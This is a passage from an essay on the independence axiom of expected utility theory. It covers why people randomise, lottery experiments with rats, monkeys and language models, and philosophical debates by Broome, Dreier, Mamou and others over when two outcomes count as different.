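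The plainly worse bets also create a problem for theories that only drop independence. A student who mixes bets with an 80% and a 20% chance of $25 can get any overall chance in between. If she chooses 60%, she should choose it again when the bets offer 75% and 25%, since it is still available and she has lost only options she didn't want. Students broke this rule in 82% of the cases where Agranov and colleagues could check it. No stable ranking of single-draw lotteries can produce such choices. If these students were following a preference, it must have been about the two-stage procedure, so reduction of compound lotteries would fail too.

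### "Chosen by the coin, not by me"

Dwenger and colleagues suggest that some people randomise to avoid responsibility. If another option turns out better, they can blame the coin instead of themselves. Suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 9, but making the decision yourself reduces that value by 2. Choosing A is then worth 8, choosing B is worth 7, and a coin toss between them is worth 9.5.

Preferring a coin toss between A and B to either option violates independence if the outcomes are just A and B. It doesn't if the outcomes include who made the decision, because "A, chosen by the coin" and "A, chosen by me" are then different outcomes, and the toss is no longer a mixture of the other two options. Similarly, people who simply enjoy tossing coins don't violate independence if the outcomes include the toss. Their enjoyment is a form of the utility of gambling.

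Adding the label "chosen by the coin" leads to testable predictions. With these numbers, the person should toss whenever the options differ by less than 4, which would explain why people randomise over a range. She should also prefer a coin that gives A 99% of the time to a fair one, since the lopsided coin is worth 9.99 and she can still blame it. In the price-list experiment, however, the ranges remained sizeable when Agranov and Ortoleva counted only rows in which participants gave each option at least a 40% chance. One could reply that using such a lopsided coin is too much like choosing A, but then the label has to depend on the odds, and the theory could again be made to fit any behaviour.

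Another test would be to let a stranger choose. This would relieve the person of responsibility, but it wouldn't offer the known odds she would want if she were trying to spread her risk. Existing evidence suggests that responsibility is a minor motive. In their survey of the field, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) report that regret explained the behaviour of only a small group in the questionnaire from the 2018 study of university applications. They also mention early results in which people who liked randomising over gains disliked it over losses. If they randomised to avoid blame, one would expect them to be at least as keen to do so over losses.

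### Two tastes in one person

In the remaining explanations, the outcomes are still sums of money. Suppose someone is torn between two attitudes to money. Under the first, each pound counts fully up to £10 and half as much after that. Under the second, each pound counts fully up to £30 and a tenth as much after that. The table shows the guaranteed sum that is worth the same as each option under each attitude.

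| Option | First attitude | Second attitude | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of £20 or nothing | £7.50 | £10.00 | £7.50 |
| 20% chance of £100, otherwise nothing | £12.00 | £7.40 | £7.40 |
| Fair toss between these two gambles | £9.25 | £8.70 | £8.70 |

If she is cautious and goes by the lower figure, she strictly prefers the toss, because each gamble is bad under one attitude while the toss is tolerable under both. She is hedging, as in a model by Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues. Her preferences are complete but violate independence. The model can also produce Allais's choices, and in the 2015 study, students who made such choices varied their answers more often (a correlation of 0.22).

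Alternatively, she may prefer one option to another only when both attitudes agree. Then she neither prefers one of the two gambles nor is indifferent between them, which violates completeness but not necessarily independence. She can choose the toss because no other option is better by both attitudes, and this would still be true if the toss cost a few pence. So paying for a coin doesn't prove that someone violates independence. If she actually preferred the toss to both gambles, she would still violate it, because the derivation doesn't rely on completeness.

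These two explanations differ when one option is a sure sum. The cautious chooser values the £20 gamble at £7.50, so she takes any larger sum and never mixes. Someone who waits for both attitudes to agree can't compare the gamble with any sum between £7.50 and £10, so she may randomise over that range. The price-list results therefore fit incomplete preferences better than this kind of hedging. In that experiment, people who were less drawn to certainty also randomised over larger ranges, which is hard to explain with a model that attributes both randomising and Allais's choices to the same caution.

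Slightly improving one option can test whether a person's preferences are incomplete. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman, 2023) describes Mira, who loves both marbles and matchsticks and cannot decide whether to give up two marbles for four matchsticks. If she were indifferent, a fifth matchstick would persuade her, but she remains undecided. She is equally undecided about giving up two matchsticks for four marbles.

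Now offer Mira a coin toss that will make one of these trades for her. Lederman argues that if she satisfies independence, she must prefer the toss to keeping what she has, although she prefers neither trade. Assume that each extra marble or matchstick is worth as much to her as the last, and that she is neutral towards risk. The argument then has three steps:

- She is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks, and likewise for marbles. By independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a four-way draw in which she gains four matchsticks, loses four matchsticks, gains four marbles or loses four marbles.
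- Improve the draw by adding four marbles when she loses matchsticks, and four matchsticks when she loses marbles. She now prefers the draw to what she has.
- In two of the four cases she now gains four matchsticks and loses either no marbles or four, which is two on average. In the other two she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks on average. By independence, replacing each pair with its average makes no difference to her, and the result is the coin toss between the two trades.

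Mira neither enjoys coin tosses nor wants to avoid making decisions, so Lederman finds it hard to see what could explain this preference. Anyone who thinks her incomplete preferences are rational must either accept that she can prefer a gamble without preferring any of its prizes or give up the independence axiom.

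## Animals and language models offered lotteries

Agranov and Ortoleva could ask their students why they had changed their answers. Rats cannot explain their choices, and a language model's explanation of an answer may not describe what produced it. To learn what these subjects count as an outcome, the experimenter therefore has to control what they receive and the state they are in when they choose.

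### Rats choosing food

In the 1980s the economists Raymond Battalio, John Kagel and Don MacDonald began testing independence on rats. MacDonald (1984), in *Experimental studies of individual choice behavior in uncertain contexts*, explains that they did so because most experiments on people used imaginary or trivial prizes, while a rat choosing food faces stakes that matter to its survival and regularly finds out what its choices bring. Kagel, Battalio and Green (1995), in *Choices over uncertain outcomes*, trace the work to discrete-trial procedures, in which an animal makes one choice at a time. Because the experimenter cannot tell a rat the odds, it has to learn them from experience. Kalenscher and van Wingerden (2011) explain in a review of animal decision making that a reward with a probability of 0.8 is one that arrives on about eight trials out of ten.

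The rats faced versions of the common-ratio problem. Battalio, Kagel and MacDonald (1990), in *Tests of 'fanning out' of indifference curves*, report that their 1985 experiments with food produced Allais's pattern. They found it again when rats chose between losses and when people chose between real losses. MacDonald, Kagel and Battalio (1991), in *Animals' Choices Over Uncertain Outcomes*, describe the violations of independence in a further experiment as "clear and systematic". The rats in that experiment also violated betweenness, a weaker axiom.

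The experimenters also tested Machina's 1982 explanation, that people become more averse to risk as the lotteries on offer get better. This would make them cautious between A and B and bolder between C and D. In the 1991 experiment, the rats behaved as Machina proposed when the worst outcome was likely, but did the opposite when the best outcome was likely. With losses, both rats and people departed from his hypothesis even where the worst outcome was likely. McGranaghan and colleagues later found that the direction of people's violations also depends on the probabilities, so this dependence seems common to both species.

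### Monkeys choosing juice

The most detailed animal tests come from Wolfram Schultz's laboratory in Cambridge. Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022), in *Risky choice*, tested three male rhesus macaques called Tigger, Ugo and Aragorn. In each trial, a monkey saw two options on a screen and moved a joystick towards one. A second later it received 0, 0.25 or 0.5 ml of juice or water. Each possible reward was shown as a horizontal bar, which was higher on the screen for a larger amount and longer for a higher probability. Each monkey had more than 10,000 training trials to learn this code.

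Each monkey then took 36 tests, repeated over many sessions. Half the tests followed Allais's original design and half followed the common-ratio design. In both, option A was a sure 0.25 ml. The experimenters counted an outright reversal if a monkey chose one side significantly more than half the time in the first pair and the other side significantly more than half the time in the second. They counted a graded change if the choice frequencies changed significantly between the pairs, even if the majority choice stayed the same.

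| Monkey | Outright reversals (36 tests) | Graded changes, Allais design (18 tests) | Graded changes, common-ratio design (18 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigger | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Ugo | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Aragorn | 0 | 8 | 9 |

Outright reversals were rare, occurring in 8% of tests. All but one went from B to C, the opposite direction to Allais's, and 41 of the 50 graded changes also went in that direction.

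The graded changes in the common-ratio tests are weak evidence against the axiom. Like the woman who took the sure $3,000 on 80% of occasions, a monkey that maximises expected utility with random errors will choose more evenly when the probabilities shrink. The Allais design avoids this problem because the gap in expected utility is the same in both pairs, so errors of a constant size should not change how often the monkey takes the safer option. The 22 graded changes there are better evidence, and some were large. The experimenters' measure of change works out as half the difference between the two pairs in how often the monkey took the safer option. The largest shift was Tigger's, whose share of safer choices rose by about 51 percentage points from the first pair to the second. The largest shift in Allais's direction was Ugo's, at 19 points.

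Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues explain the pattern with prospect theory. For gains, it uses the same formula as Buchak's theory, with a probability-weighting function in place of her risk function. The function they fitted to Tigger's choices gives a 20% chance a weight of 0.36, a 50% chance a weight of 0.81 and a 70% chance a weight of 0.94. Tigger's utility was almost proportional to the amount of juice, so we can assign 0.25 ml a utility of 0.5 and 0.5 ml a utility of 1. The table applies these figures to one possible test.

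| Option | 0.5 ml | 0.25 ml | Nothing | Value to Tigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.65 |
| C | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.40 |
| D | 20% | 0 | 80% | 0.36 |

Tigger should choose B and then C. Moving from A to B or from C to D gains 0.18 from the chance of the larger drink. The first move loses only 0.03 because the chance of getting any juice falls from 100% to 70%, while the second loses 0.22 because that chance falls from 50% to 20%.

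The model with probability weighting fitted all three monkeys' choices better than expected utility did. It also predicted a separate set of choices better for Tigger and Aragorn, though not clearly for Ugo. But in the Allais-design tests, where expected utility predicts no change in preference, the predicted and measured changes correlated at only 0.21 to 0.46. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues acknowledge that a different account of random error might explain the violations without probability weighting.

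They also estimated how their monkeys would have behaved in 39 human experiments of Allais's type, and got the direction of the change right in 82% of them, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common direction. In *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*, Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023) gave the same kind of common-ratio tests to 126 people, with prizes of $0, $10 and $20, and to Tigger and Aragorn, who together made more than 42,000 choices. The two species seemed to take similar risks but violate the axiom in different choices. A statistical model fitted to the people's choices predicted the monkeys' choices well, with correlations above 0.8, but a model fitted to the people's violations did not predict the monkeys' violations, with a correlation of 0.08. Both monkeys showed significant violations in both directions, while the people's averaged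 choices showed none.

### Odds learned from experience

Tigger may give a 20% chance a weight of 0.36 because Tigger knows the chance is 20% but cares about it more than expected utility allows, or because Tigger thinks the chance is 36%. An expected utility maximiser with such mistaken beliefs would value each of the four options in the table as Tigger does. By its estimates, D replaces B's entire 58% chance of 0.25 ml with nothing, while C replaces only a 19% chance. The two pairs then no longer differ by a single shared component, so independence doesn't apply.

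Experience should help to distinguish a mistaken belief about the odds from an attitude to known odds, because the belief ought to fade as the animal sees more results and the attitude need not. Critics of the rat experiments had suggested that the rats might not have learned enough. The Cambridge monkeys had worked with these gambles for months, over tens of thousands of trials, which counts against simple ignorance. A monkey could still misread the bars, however long it practised. Experimenters could test that by showing monkeys the same odds as pie charts, as they did for people. The shape of the weighting function also seems to depend on the procedure. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues report that earlier monkey experiments found one shape when the probabilities varied unpredictably from trial to trial and roughly the opposite shape when the trials came in blocks.

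Small probabilities are the hardest to learn. If an animal tries a 20% option and a 25% option 20 times each, there is roughly a 40% chance that the 20% option will yield a prize at least as often as the 25% option. Suppose the smaller prize has a utility of 0.85 and the larger prize a utility of 1. The animal prefers the smaller prize for sure to an 80% chance of the larger one, because the expected utilities are 0.85 and 0.80. It should then also prefer a 25% chance of the smaller prize to a 20% chance of the larger one. But if it has learned only that both options yield a prize about 22% of the time, it chooses the larger prize, because the expected utilities appear to be 0.22 and 0.19. An observer who uses the true odds will record these two choices as a violation of independence.

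Kalenscher and van Wingerden report that people usually give rare events too much weight when someone describes the odds and too little when they learn the odds from experience. They cite *Perceptual accuracy and conflicting effects of certainty on risk-taking behaviour*, by Shafir, Reich and colleagues, as evidence that this difference comes from noisy perception. When the experimenters made the rewards easier to perceive, both bees and people went back to overweighting rare events.

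An animal that meets the same gamble repeatedly may treat it as a delayed reward rather than a gamble. If a reward arrives on half of all trials, the animal may see it as one that takes two trials to arrive. Treating the gamble this way can by itself produce Allais's pattern. Suppose each missed trial delays food by five seconds, and the animal values a reward by dividing its size by one plus the average delay in seconds, a formula the psychologist James Mazur proposed in 1987.

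| Reward | Average delay | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 pellets for sure | 0 seconds | 3 |
| 4 pellets with probability 0.8 | 1.25 seconds | 1.78 |
| 3 pellets with probability 0.25 | 15 seconds | 0.188 |
| 4 pellets with probability 0.2 | 20 seconds | 0.190 |

The animal takes the sure three pellets but chooses the four when the odds of both rewards are lowered. One explanation is that it is comparing rewards at different times, so the lower-odds pair is not the first pair mixed with a chance of nothing. The experimenter can test this by changing the gap between trials while keeping the odds fixed. If a missed trial means a wait of only one second, the animal should prefer four pellets with probability 0.8, worth 3.2 on average, to the sure three. This explanation fits the Cambridge monkeys less well, because the computer shuffled the gambles and a monkey that lost one usually faced a different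 choice next.

### Thirst and earlier rewards

People in these experiments are usually paid for one choice picked at random, but a monkey drinks every reward it wins. Over 400 trials, a monkey that always takes a sure 0.25 ml drinks 100 ml, while one that always takes a 20% chance of 0.5 ml drinks about 40 ml. If the experimenter offered A and B on one day and C and D on another, the monkey would drink less on the second day and so be thirstier. The same 0.25 ml could have a different utility for a thirsty monkey than for a nearly full one, so the monkey's preference could change without violating the axiom. The Cambridge experimenters shuffled the two pairs within a session, which makes the average thirst about the same for both.

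*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) showed that hunger can make starlings' choices look irrational. The experiment tested the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which says that adding an inferior option should not change the preference between the others. This is a different axiom from the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The birds chose between a larger meal after a longer delay and a smaller meal after a shorter one. They also encountered a third option that was worse than either, in two versions that supplied different amounts of food. The birds chose the larger meal more often with the version that supplied less food, so the inferior option seemed to be affecting their preference.

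The experimenters then used extra food to equalise what the birds ate under both versions, and the effect disappeared. When they removed the third option and varied only the extra food, the effect came back. Each group that met the third option had only six birds, and without extra food the shift narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), but the experiment that varied only food gave a clear result. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that differences in food intake may also explain some earlier findings about hummingbirds. Kalenscher and van Wingerden list those findings as violations of "the independence axiom", although they too concern irrelevant alternatives.

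An animal may also judge a reward against what it has become used to. Kalenscher and van Wingerden describe starlings that reversed their attitude to risk depending on whether the rewards were above or below a familiar standard. Such an animal would value 0.25 ml less after a run of large drinks than after a run of nothing. Experimenters can record the recent run of rewards, just as they can record thirst. If the recent run explains the violations, they should disappear when experimenters compare only trials that followed similar runs.

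### Language models

An experimenter can ask a language model each question in a new conversation, so that no earlier prize or question affects the answer. But unlike the monkeys, which drank what they chose, a model doesn't receive the prizes it chooses, so its answers are stated choices, like the replies to Allais's questionnaire.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered at once, but the score combines all four axioms and does not measure independence alone. They studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, more closely. With reasoning switched on, it almost always chose the gamble when the gamble's average payoff was higher than the sure sum, and the sure sum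 otherwise. Following that rule satisfies independence, but a model can follow it by treating the question as arithmetic, whether or not it has preferences about money.

When prompted to feel even mild fear, the model never gambled. In an illustration of its reasoning, the model calculates that the gamble has the higher average payoff and then declines, "since the user wants me to show fear". If that is why it declines, the outcome it is choosing includes doing what the user asked as well as the money. Tak and colleagues also induced fear without changing the prompt, by adding a pattern associated with fear to the model's internal activity. The model then became more cautious but still responded to the size of the average payoff. Both methods slightly lowered the share of decisions that satisfied the axioms.

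Qwen3-4B also strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance to an otherwise equivalent bet with unknown odds. This resembles the preference for known odds that Ellsberg described, but a single choice can't violate the independence axiom. To test for a violation, the experimenter would also need to offer the opposite bet on the same unknown odds.

Other studies test related properties. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which argues that language models have coherent value systems, examines an "expected utility property", meaning that a lottery's value should equal the average utility of its outcomes. A model with this property satisfies independence for those outcomes, but if a model lacks it, this does not show which axiom the model violates. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) checks open and frontier models against six axioms and finds that they largely comply, though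 least well with independence of irrelevant alternatives. This is the axiom discussed for starlings, which differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. The same study found that many models favour one position on the page when choosing between two identical investment portfolios. The choice makes no difference when the portfolios are identical, but a test of independence should still swap the order of the options. Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies, so the results may not hold for current ones.

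Even a clear Allais pattern in a model's answers would not prove that the model violates independence. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which develops a consistency test and applies it to a language model, cites Isaac Levi's 1986 account of Allais's choices as incomplete preferences. Suppose a model's answers draw on two utility functions, one that assigns 0, 10 and 13 to winning nothing, 100 million and 500 million, and another that assigns them 0, 10 and 10.5. B and D have higher expected utility under the first function, and A and C under the second. If neither function takes priority, the model may answer A to one question and D to the other without violating independence. An experimenter could check for incomplete preferences as with Mira's fifth matchstick, by letting the model answer "no preference" and then slightly improving one option.

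## When two outcomes may be counted as different

The experimenters who gave both groups of starlings the same amount of food assumed that hunger can change what a meal is worth to a bird. Hardly anyone would object to that, but people disagree much more about outcomes such as "Abby gets the treat after a fair toss" or "Atlanta, after a good chance of California". Philosophers have proposed several rules, called *principles of individuation*, for deciding when two outcomes may count as different. Much of this work responds to John Broome, who argued in 1991 that without such a rule nobody could break even the simplest axioms of decision theory.

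### Sen's cake and Broome's argument

Amartya Sen describes a guest who picks a slice of cake before someone else does and, out of politeness, never takes the largest slice available. She takes the medium slice when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but the small slice when offered only the small and the medium. No single ranking of the slices can produce both choices, because the first puts medium above small and the second puts small above medium. In Baccelli and Mongin's terms, she violates the *contraction property*, which requires that if you choose an option from a menu, you still choose it when some of the other options are removed.

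*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) gives a version with fruit that violates transitivity. Your host offers you two pieces of fruit and keeps the one you leave. You choose a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but out of politeness you choose a small apple over a big one, so your preferences form a cycle. The cycle disappears if "a big apple, leaving an orange" and "a big apple, leaving a small apple" count as different outcomes, with the first ranked highest and the second lowest.

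Politeness is a good reason to count the two as different outcomes, but outcomes can also be separated without a good reason. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) imagines an investor, Herb, whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of how he feels about each pairing. If "Fiat, offered with Renault" and "Fiat, offered with Volkswagen" count as different outcomes, Herb's preferences are transitive too. Any cyclic preferences can be made transitive in this way, so transitivity no longer rules out any preferences.

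Broome used this argument against a view he called moderate Humeanism. David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger. A moderate Humean thinks that a combination of preferences can be irrational but a single preference cannot. Broome saw two ways to stop transitivity from becoming empty. We can refuse to count the two Fiats as different outcomes, or we can count them as different and require Herb to be indifferent between them. Both forbid Herb to prefer one Fiat to the other, which a Humean cannot do. Broome concluded that Humeans must accept any pattern of choices.

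### The rules applied to the mother's coin

Baccelli and Mongin take their list of rules from Lara Buchak, who extracted the second and third from less explicit passages by James Dreier and Philip Pettit:

- Broome: two outcomes are different if and only if some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
- Dreier: they are different if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other.
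- Pettit: they are different if and only if they differ in properties that the agent wants or wants to avoid.

The mother prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child. This violates independence only if "Abby won the toss" and "Abby was picked" count as the same outcome. The first two rules can give different answers about whether they do, depending on why she prefers the toss.

| Why the mother prefers the toss | Broome's rule | Dreier's rule |
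|---|---|---|
| She thinks a fair draw treats the children better | Different | Different |
| She likes a treat more if a silver coin awarded it | Same | Different |
| Habit (she doesn't mind how the winner got the treat) | Different | Same |

Applying Broome's rule requires an ethical judgment. The first row is marked "different" only because Broome thinks that unfairness makes an outcome worse. A critic who thinks that a lost chance is worth nothing could apply the same rule and conclude that the mother violates independence. Baccelli and Mongin add that "rational" is ambiguous here. In a thin sense, the mother is rational if her choices fit together once we assume that she cares about fairness, but the silver coin then passes as well. In a thick sense, we also have to ask whether fairness is worth caring about when the prize is an ice cream. Filipović suspects that the rule is circular.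 Someone who turns down a mountain trip may feel silly watching a film about mountains at home. To decide whether this feeling makes staying at home a different outcome, we need to know whether it makes staying at home worse, which seems hard to settle without first deciding whether it is rational to mind the feeling.

Dreier dislikes Broome's rule because, as the third row shows, it lets an observer separate the outcomes, give the fair ones a higher utility and declare the mother's choices rational even though she has no such preference. Dreier would instead ask her whether she prefers the fair outcomes. She can never choose between "Abby wins a fair toss" and "Abby is picked", because nobody can guarantee that Abby will win a fair toss. Dreier calls such preferences *non-practical* and thinks people can discover them by imagining the comparison.

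Filipović objects that Herb could easily pass this test, since he may well say that he prefers one Fiat to the other. Mamou objects that it is often unclear which comparison the agent should imagine. In Broome's main example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because refusing the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. Dreier would ask whether he prefers "home, when the alternative was Rome" to mountaineering. Mamou's Mauricette makes the same three choices, but only because Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. She may answer no to Dreier's question, although her choices make as much sense as Maurice's. We would have to ask her about Rome instead, and in general about every outcome that might change with the alternatives. The mother's case is easier, because we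 only have to ask how she feels about a child winning the treat and a child being given it.

The mother who tosses out of habit is indifferent between Abby's getting the treat and Ben's getting it, so Dreier's rule, taken literally, counts these as the same outcome too. The toss and the sure gift are then the same lottery, yet she prefers one to the other. That is a more basic failure than violating independence, and it resembles the preference of Ellsberg's bettor for red over black when both have a probability of 1/3. Pettit's rule avoids this because the mother wants Abby to have a treat and also wants Ben to have one, and these are different properties. In most other cases, Baccelli and Mongin doubt that Pettit's rule differs from Dreier's, because the properties an agent wants are her reasons for preferring one outcome to another.

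Gustafsson's rule, which he needs for his money pumps, is close to Broome's. It treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain. The words "for certain" make the rule hard to apply to the mother's case, because a toss that Abby is certain to win isn't fair. "Abby wins a fair toss" therefore cannot be a sure prospect until the coin has landed.

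Buchak objects to what she calls *global redescriptions*. A global property belongs to an option as a whole, such as its worst prize or how widely its prizes are spread. Fairness appears to be one, because we cannot tell whether a toss was fair by looking only at the branch where Abby wins. If a modeller may include every global property of a lottery in the description of each prize, every lottery gets its own set of outcomes and the theory becomes trivial, as in the relabelling proof. Including only one global property, such as fairness, doesn't have this effect. Many different draws are fair, so a utility inferred from one applies to the others.

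### Whether Humeans need a rule

Mamou thinks that Humeans can escape Broome's argument without adopting any of these rules. A textbook decision problem comes with an unstated assumption that its description includes everything the agent cares about. If the outcomes of a bet are sums of money, for example, the author is assuming that the bettor doesn't also enjoy the colour of the ball. Herb can describe his choices with one Fiat or with two, but he cannot claim that both descriptions list exactly what he cares about. If the pairing doesn't matter to him, his preferences are intransitive and violate the theory, so the theory still rules something out. It takes the description as given, and Mamou wants a separate theory for deciding which description is right.

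Mamou's example is an experiment about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. They also prefer a one-third chance that nobody will die to the certainty that 400 will die, although these are the same two programmes in different words. Researchers usually call such people inconsistent. Mamou points out that this assumes they care only about how many people live or die, and that "being saved" and "not dying" are the same to them. He wants to keep the two theories separate because, if one theory handled both tasks, anyone who chose badly could blame the description.

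Filipović replies that this only moves the problem. If the agent's own interests determine both what the outcomes are and how she ranks them, the two will almost never conflict. Whenever she ranks Fiat in two different places, her reason for doing so also makes Fiat two outcomes. Banning labels that mention the alternatives would not help much, since Herb could say that Italian carmakers do worse when set beside German ones because of what happened in the Second World War.

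Herb is an easier case for Mamou than Filipović suggests. If Herb wants only a high return, then the pairing doesn't matter to him by his own account, and he should be indifferent between two Fiat shares that will pay the same. If he still prefers one, a high return isn't his only aim. That makes him odd but not inconsistent, and a Humean can accept it. Filipović's criticism is stronger as a point about evidence, because someone who sees only Herb's choices cannot tell whether a high return is his only aim.

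External limits such as Broome's exclude cases like Herb's, but Filipović thinks their drawbacks are too great. They require a theory of what is worth caring about, and what counts will vary with the setting, as ideas of cowardice do. They also weaken the axiom's appeal, because "preferences should be transitive" no longer sounds obvious once "under the correct description" is added. Filipović proposes keeping outcomes coarse and accepting that transitivity, and presumably independence, are not rules for every situation. An outcome would then be something a person can choose, trade and end up with regardless of the alternatives. Someone with Herb's preferences could still choose sensibly by taking the first share that was good enough.

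This proposal excludes "nothing, after turning down a guarantee", because that outcome depends on a rejected alternative. Its implication for the mother is less clear. Filipović allows an outcome to include its history, so $100 that was stolen differs from $100 received as a gift. A treat that Abby won in a fair toss also has a history, which stays the same whatever the other options were. But a coarse outcome seems to have to be one that the mother could choose directly, and before the toss she could not simply choose for Abby to have won the treat in a fair toss.

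### Incomplete, vacuous and isolated

Baccelli and Mongin think all these rules miss the main problems, because the rules determine only whether someone may use a given redescription. Baccelli and Mongin raise three objections to redescriptions themselves.

The first problem is that many redescriptions of outcomes are incomplete. A modeller who relabels one outcome in Allais's table "nothing, with regret" accounts for regret in that cell and ignores it elsewhere. A modeller who labels the mother's outcomes "fair" must also say what the label means for a biased coin, for drawing straws and for a second toss after Ben complains.

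The second objection is that redescriptions are logically trivial. They make the puzzling choice consistent with the axioms only vacuously, whereas an axiom ought to imply that choice. Baccelli and Mongin illustrate this with a theory by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura, in which a social norm rules out some of the options on each menu. Under the norm "never take the largest slice", the guest may take only the small slice from the first menu below, and either the small or the medium slice from the second.

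| Menu | What the norm allows | What the guest takes |
|---|---|---|
| Small, medium | Small | Small |
| Small, medium, large | Small, medium | Medium |

Baccelli and Mongin restrict the contraction property to options that the norm allows on both menus. The guest satisfies this version only because the norm forbids the medium slice on the shorter menu. She would violate it if she took the small slice from a plate of four and the medium slice from a plate of three, because the norm allows the small slice on both plates.

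Another description that Baccelli and Mongin mention seems to avoid the charge entirely. Suppose the outcomes are "the largest slice", "the next-to-largest slice" and "the smallest slice", and a plate of two slices offers only the first two. The guest takes the next-to-largest slice from the plate of three. The contraction property then implies, as Baccelli and Mongin wanted, that she will take the next-to-largest slice from the plate of two, and she does. They write that the property holds vacuously here too, but every outcome on the plate of two is also on the plate of three.

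The third charge is that redescriptions are not connected to existing theory. Economists have worked out theories of regret, disappointment and choices that depend on the menu, and Baccelli and Mongin think a redescription should have to hold up when translated into one of them. In their view, Sen's cases pass this test but save the axiom only vacuously, Allais's case fails, and Ellsberg's comes close to passing. They don't examine the mother's case. The worked-out theory closest to it is Epstein and Segal's, which explains her toss by giving up independence. Her redescription therefore fails the test, as the Allais chooser's does.

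Baccelli and Mongin would choose Dreier's rule if they had to pick one, and would fall back on Broome's when nobody can ask the agent. They doubt that asking works in complicated cases. Someone who chose A and D may say that she feared regret, but we can't tell from this answer whether she counts winning nothing as one outcome or two.

### Schwarz's case for having no limit

Schwarz rejects every substantive limit, and argues that those of Broome and Gustafsson misdescribe people with irrational desires. For example, the mother who likes silver coins would pay a little extra to toss a silver coin rather than a copper one. If rationality requires her not to care about the metal, then under Broome's and Gustafsson's rules her utility function must give both outcomes the same value, so she fails to maximise expected utility when she pays. Schwarz thinks that she does exactly what she should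 do, given what she wants, and that only her desire is irrational. Gustafsson's own definitions conflict in such a case, because he defines a final outcome as a description of everything the agent cares about, and this mother cares about the metal.

It follows that any behaviour can fit expected utility theory. Schwarz accepts this, because someone's only goal could be to behave in exactly that way. He denies that the approach is ad hoc, since one can adopt a single policy for every case, for instance by taking an outcome to be a complete possible world, or by following David Lewis in making it just specific enough to settle everything the agent cares about. He also sees no reason to treat a list of material goods as the default description of an outcome.

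The charge of isolation doesn't trouble Schwarz either, because he wants an account of how any goals and beliefs bear on action, and theories of regret or politeness allow for only a few goals. Economists need something more restrictive because they have to predict what people will buy. Schwarz suggests that even they could keep the expected utility rule and restrict the utility function, and he notes that Richard Pettigrew has rewritten Buchak's theory in this way.

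Schwarz accepts that, on his view, nobody can use independence to criticise the mother or Allais's chooser without first finding out what that person cares about. Anyone who wants to predict choices must still decide which restrictions to put on the utility function.

### Describing outcomes by a short list of properties

Franz Dietrich and Christian List developed a formal framework close to Pettit's idea. Some of an option's properties belong to the option itself, such as the size of a slice, and others relate it to the situation, such as being the largest slice on the plate. The agent ranks bundles of the properties they care about, and this ranking stays the same across situations.

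Suppose Sen's guest prefers any slice that isn't the largest on the plate to the one that is, and otherwise prefers more cake. This ranking produces both of her choices. It also predicts that she will take the large slice if the host adds an extra-large one to the other three. Taking the small slice would contradict her choice from the plate of three, where she preferred the medium slice to the small one and neither was the largest.

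The framework alone doesn't exclude Herb's choices, because a modeller can add "offered with Renault" to the list of properties. But that property helps explain only one of his three choices, whereas "largest on the plate" applies to every plate of cake. If the list is shorter, each property on it has to explain more choices.

### Fitting some choices and predicting others

A modeller can therefore fix the list of properties using some of the agent's choices and then test it on new ones. Suppose an ice cream shrinks by 40% while the mother looks for a coin, and she tosses anyway. There are at least two explanations. She may maximise expected utility and value "a smaller ice cream, after a fair toss" more than "a whole ice cream, for the child I picked". Or she may care only about the children's expected shares and score each option by their sum minus half the square of their difference, as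 in one of the rules for allocating a kidney. Under that rule, giving Abby the whole ice cream scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the toss scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the freezer has failed and there is no ice cream, and the mother must decide now what to do if it survived. Under the first explanation, both options have the same added chance of "no ice cream for anyone", so independence requires her to choose the toss again. Under the second, giving the ice cream to Abby now scores 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, while the toss scores 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3, so she gives it to Abby. With the labels "fair" and "picked", independence therefore yields a prediction about the freezer case that could be wrong, even though it did not constrain her original choice.

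If she does give the ice cream to Abby, a modeller can add a third label, "picked, after the freezer might have failed". But the modeller gets this label from the choice it is meant to explain. Fixing the list of labels in advance prevents this. Suppose we have 20 of the mother's choices and use ten to fit each description. A description with separate outcomes for every lottery will fit those ten perfectly but predict nothing about the rest. A description with two labels may fail to fit one or two of the first ten, but it also makes predictions about the others, which is a reason to prefer simple descriptions even if we don't care about elegance.

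Prediction cannot settle whether a preference is sensible, which Broome wanted a rule to do. If the mother's love of silver coins predicts her choices perfectly, it belongs in a description of her, whether or not it is sensible. The method also requires many choices from the same agent, so it cannot be used for a couple who settle somewhere permanently, because they choose only once.

### What "natural" could mean

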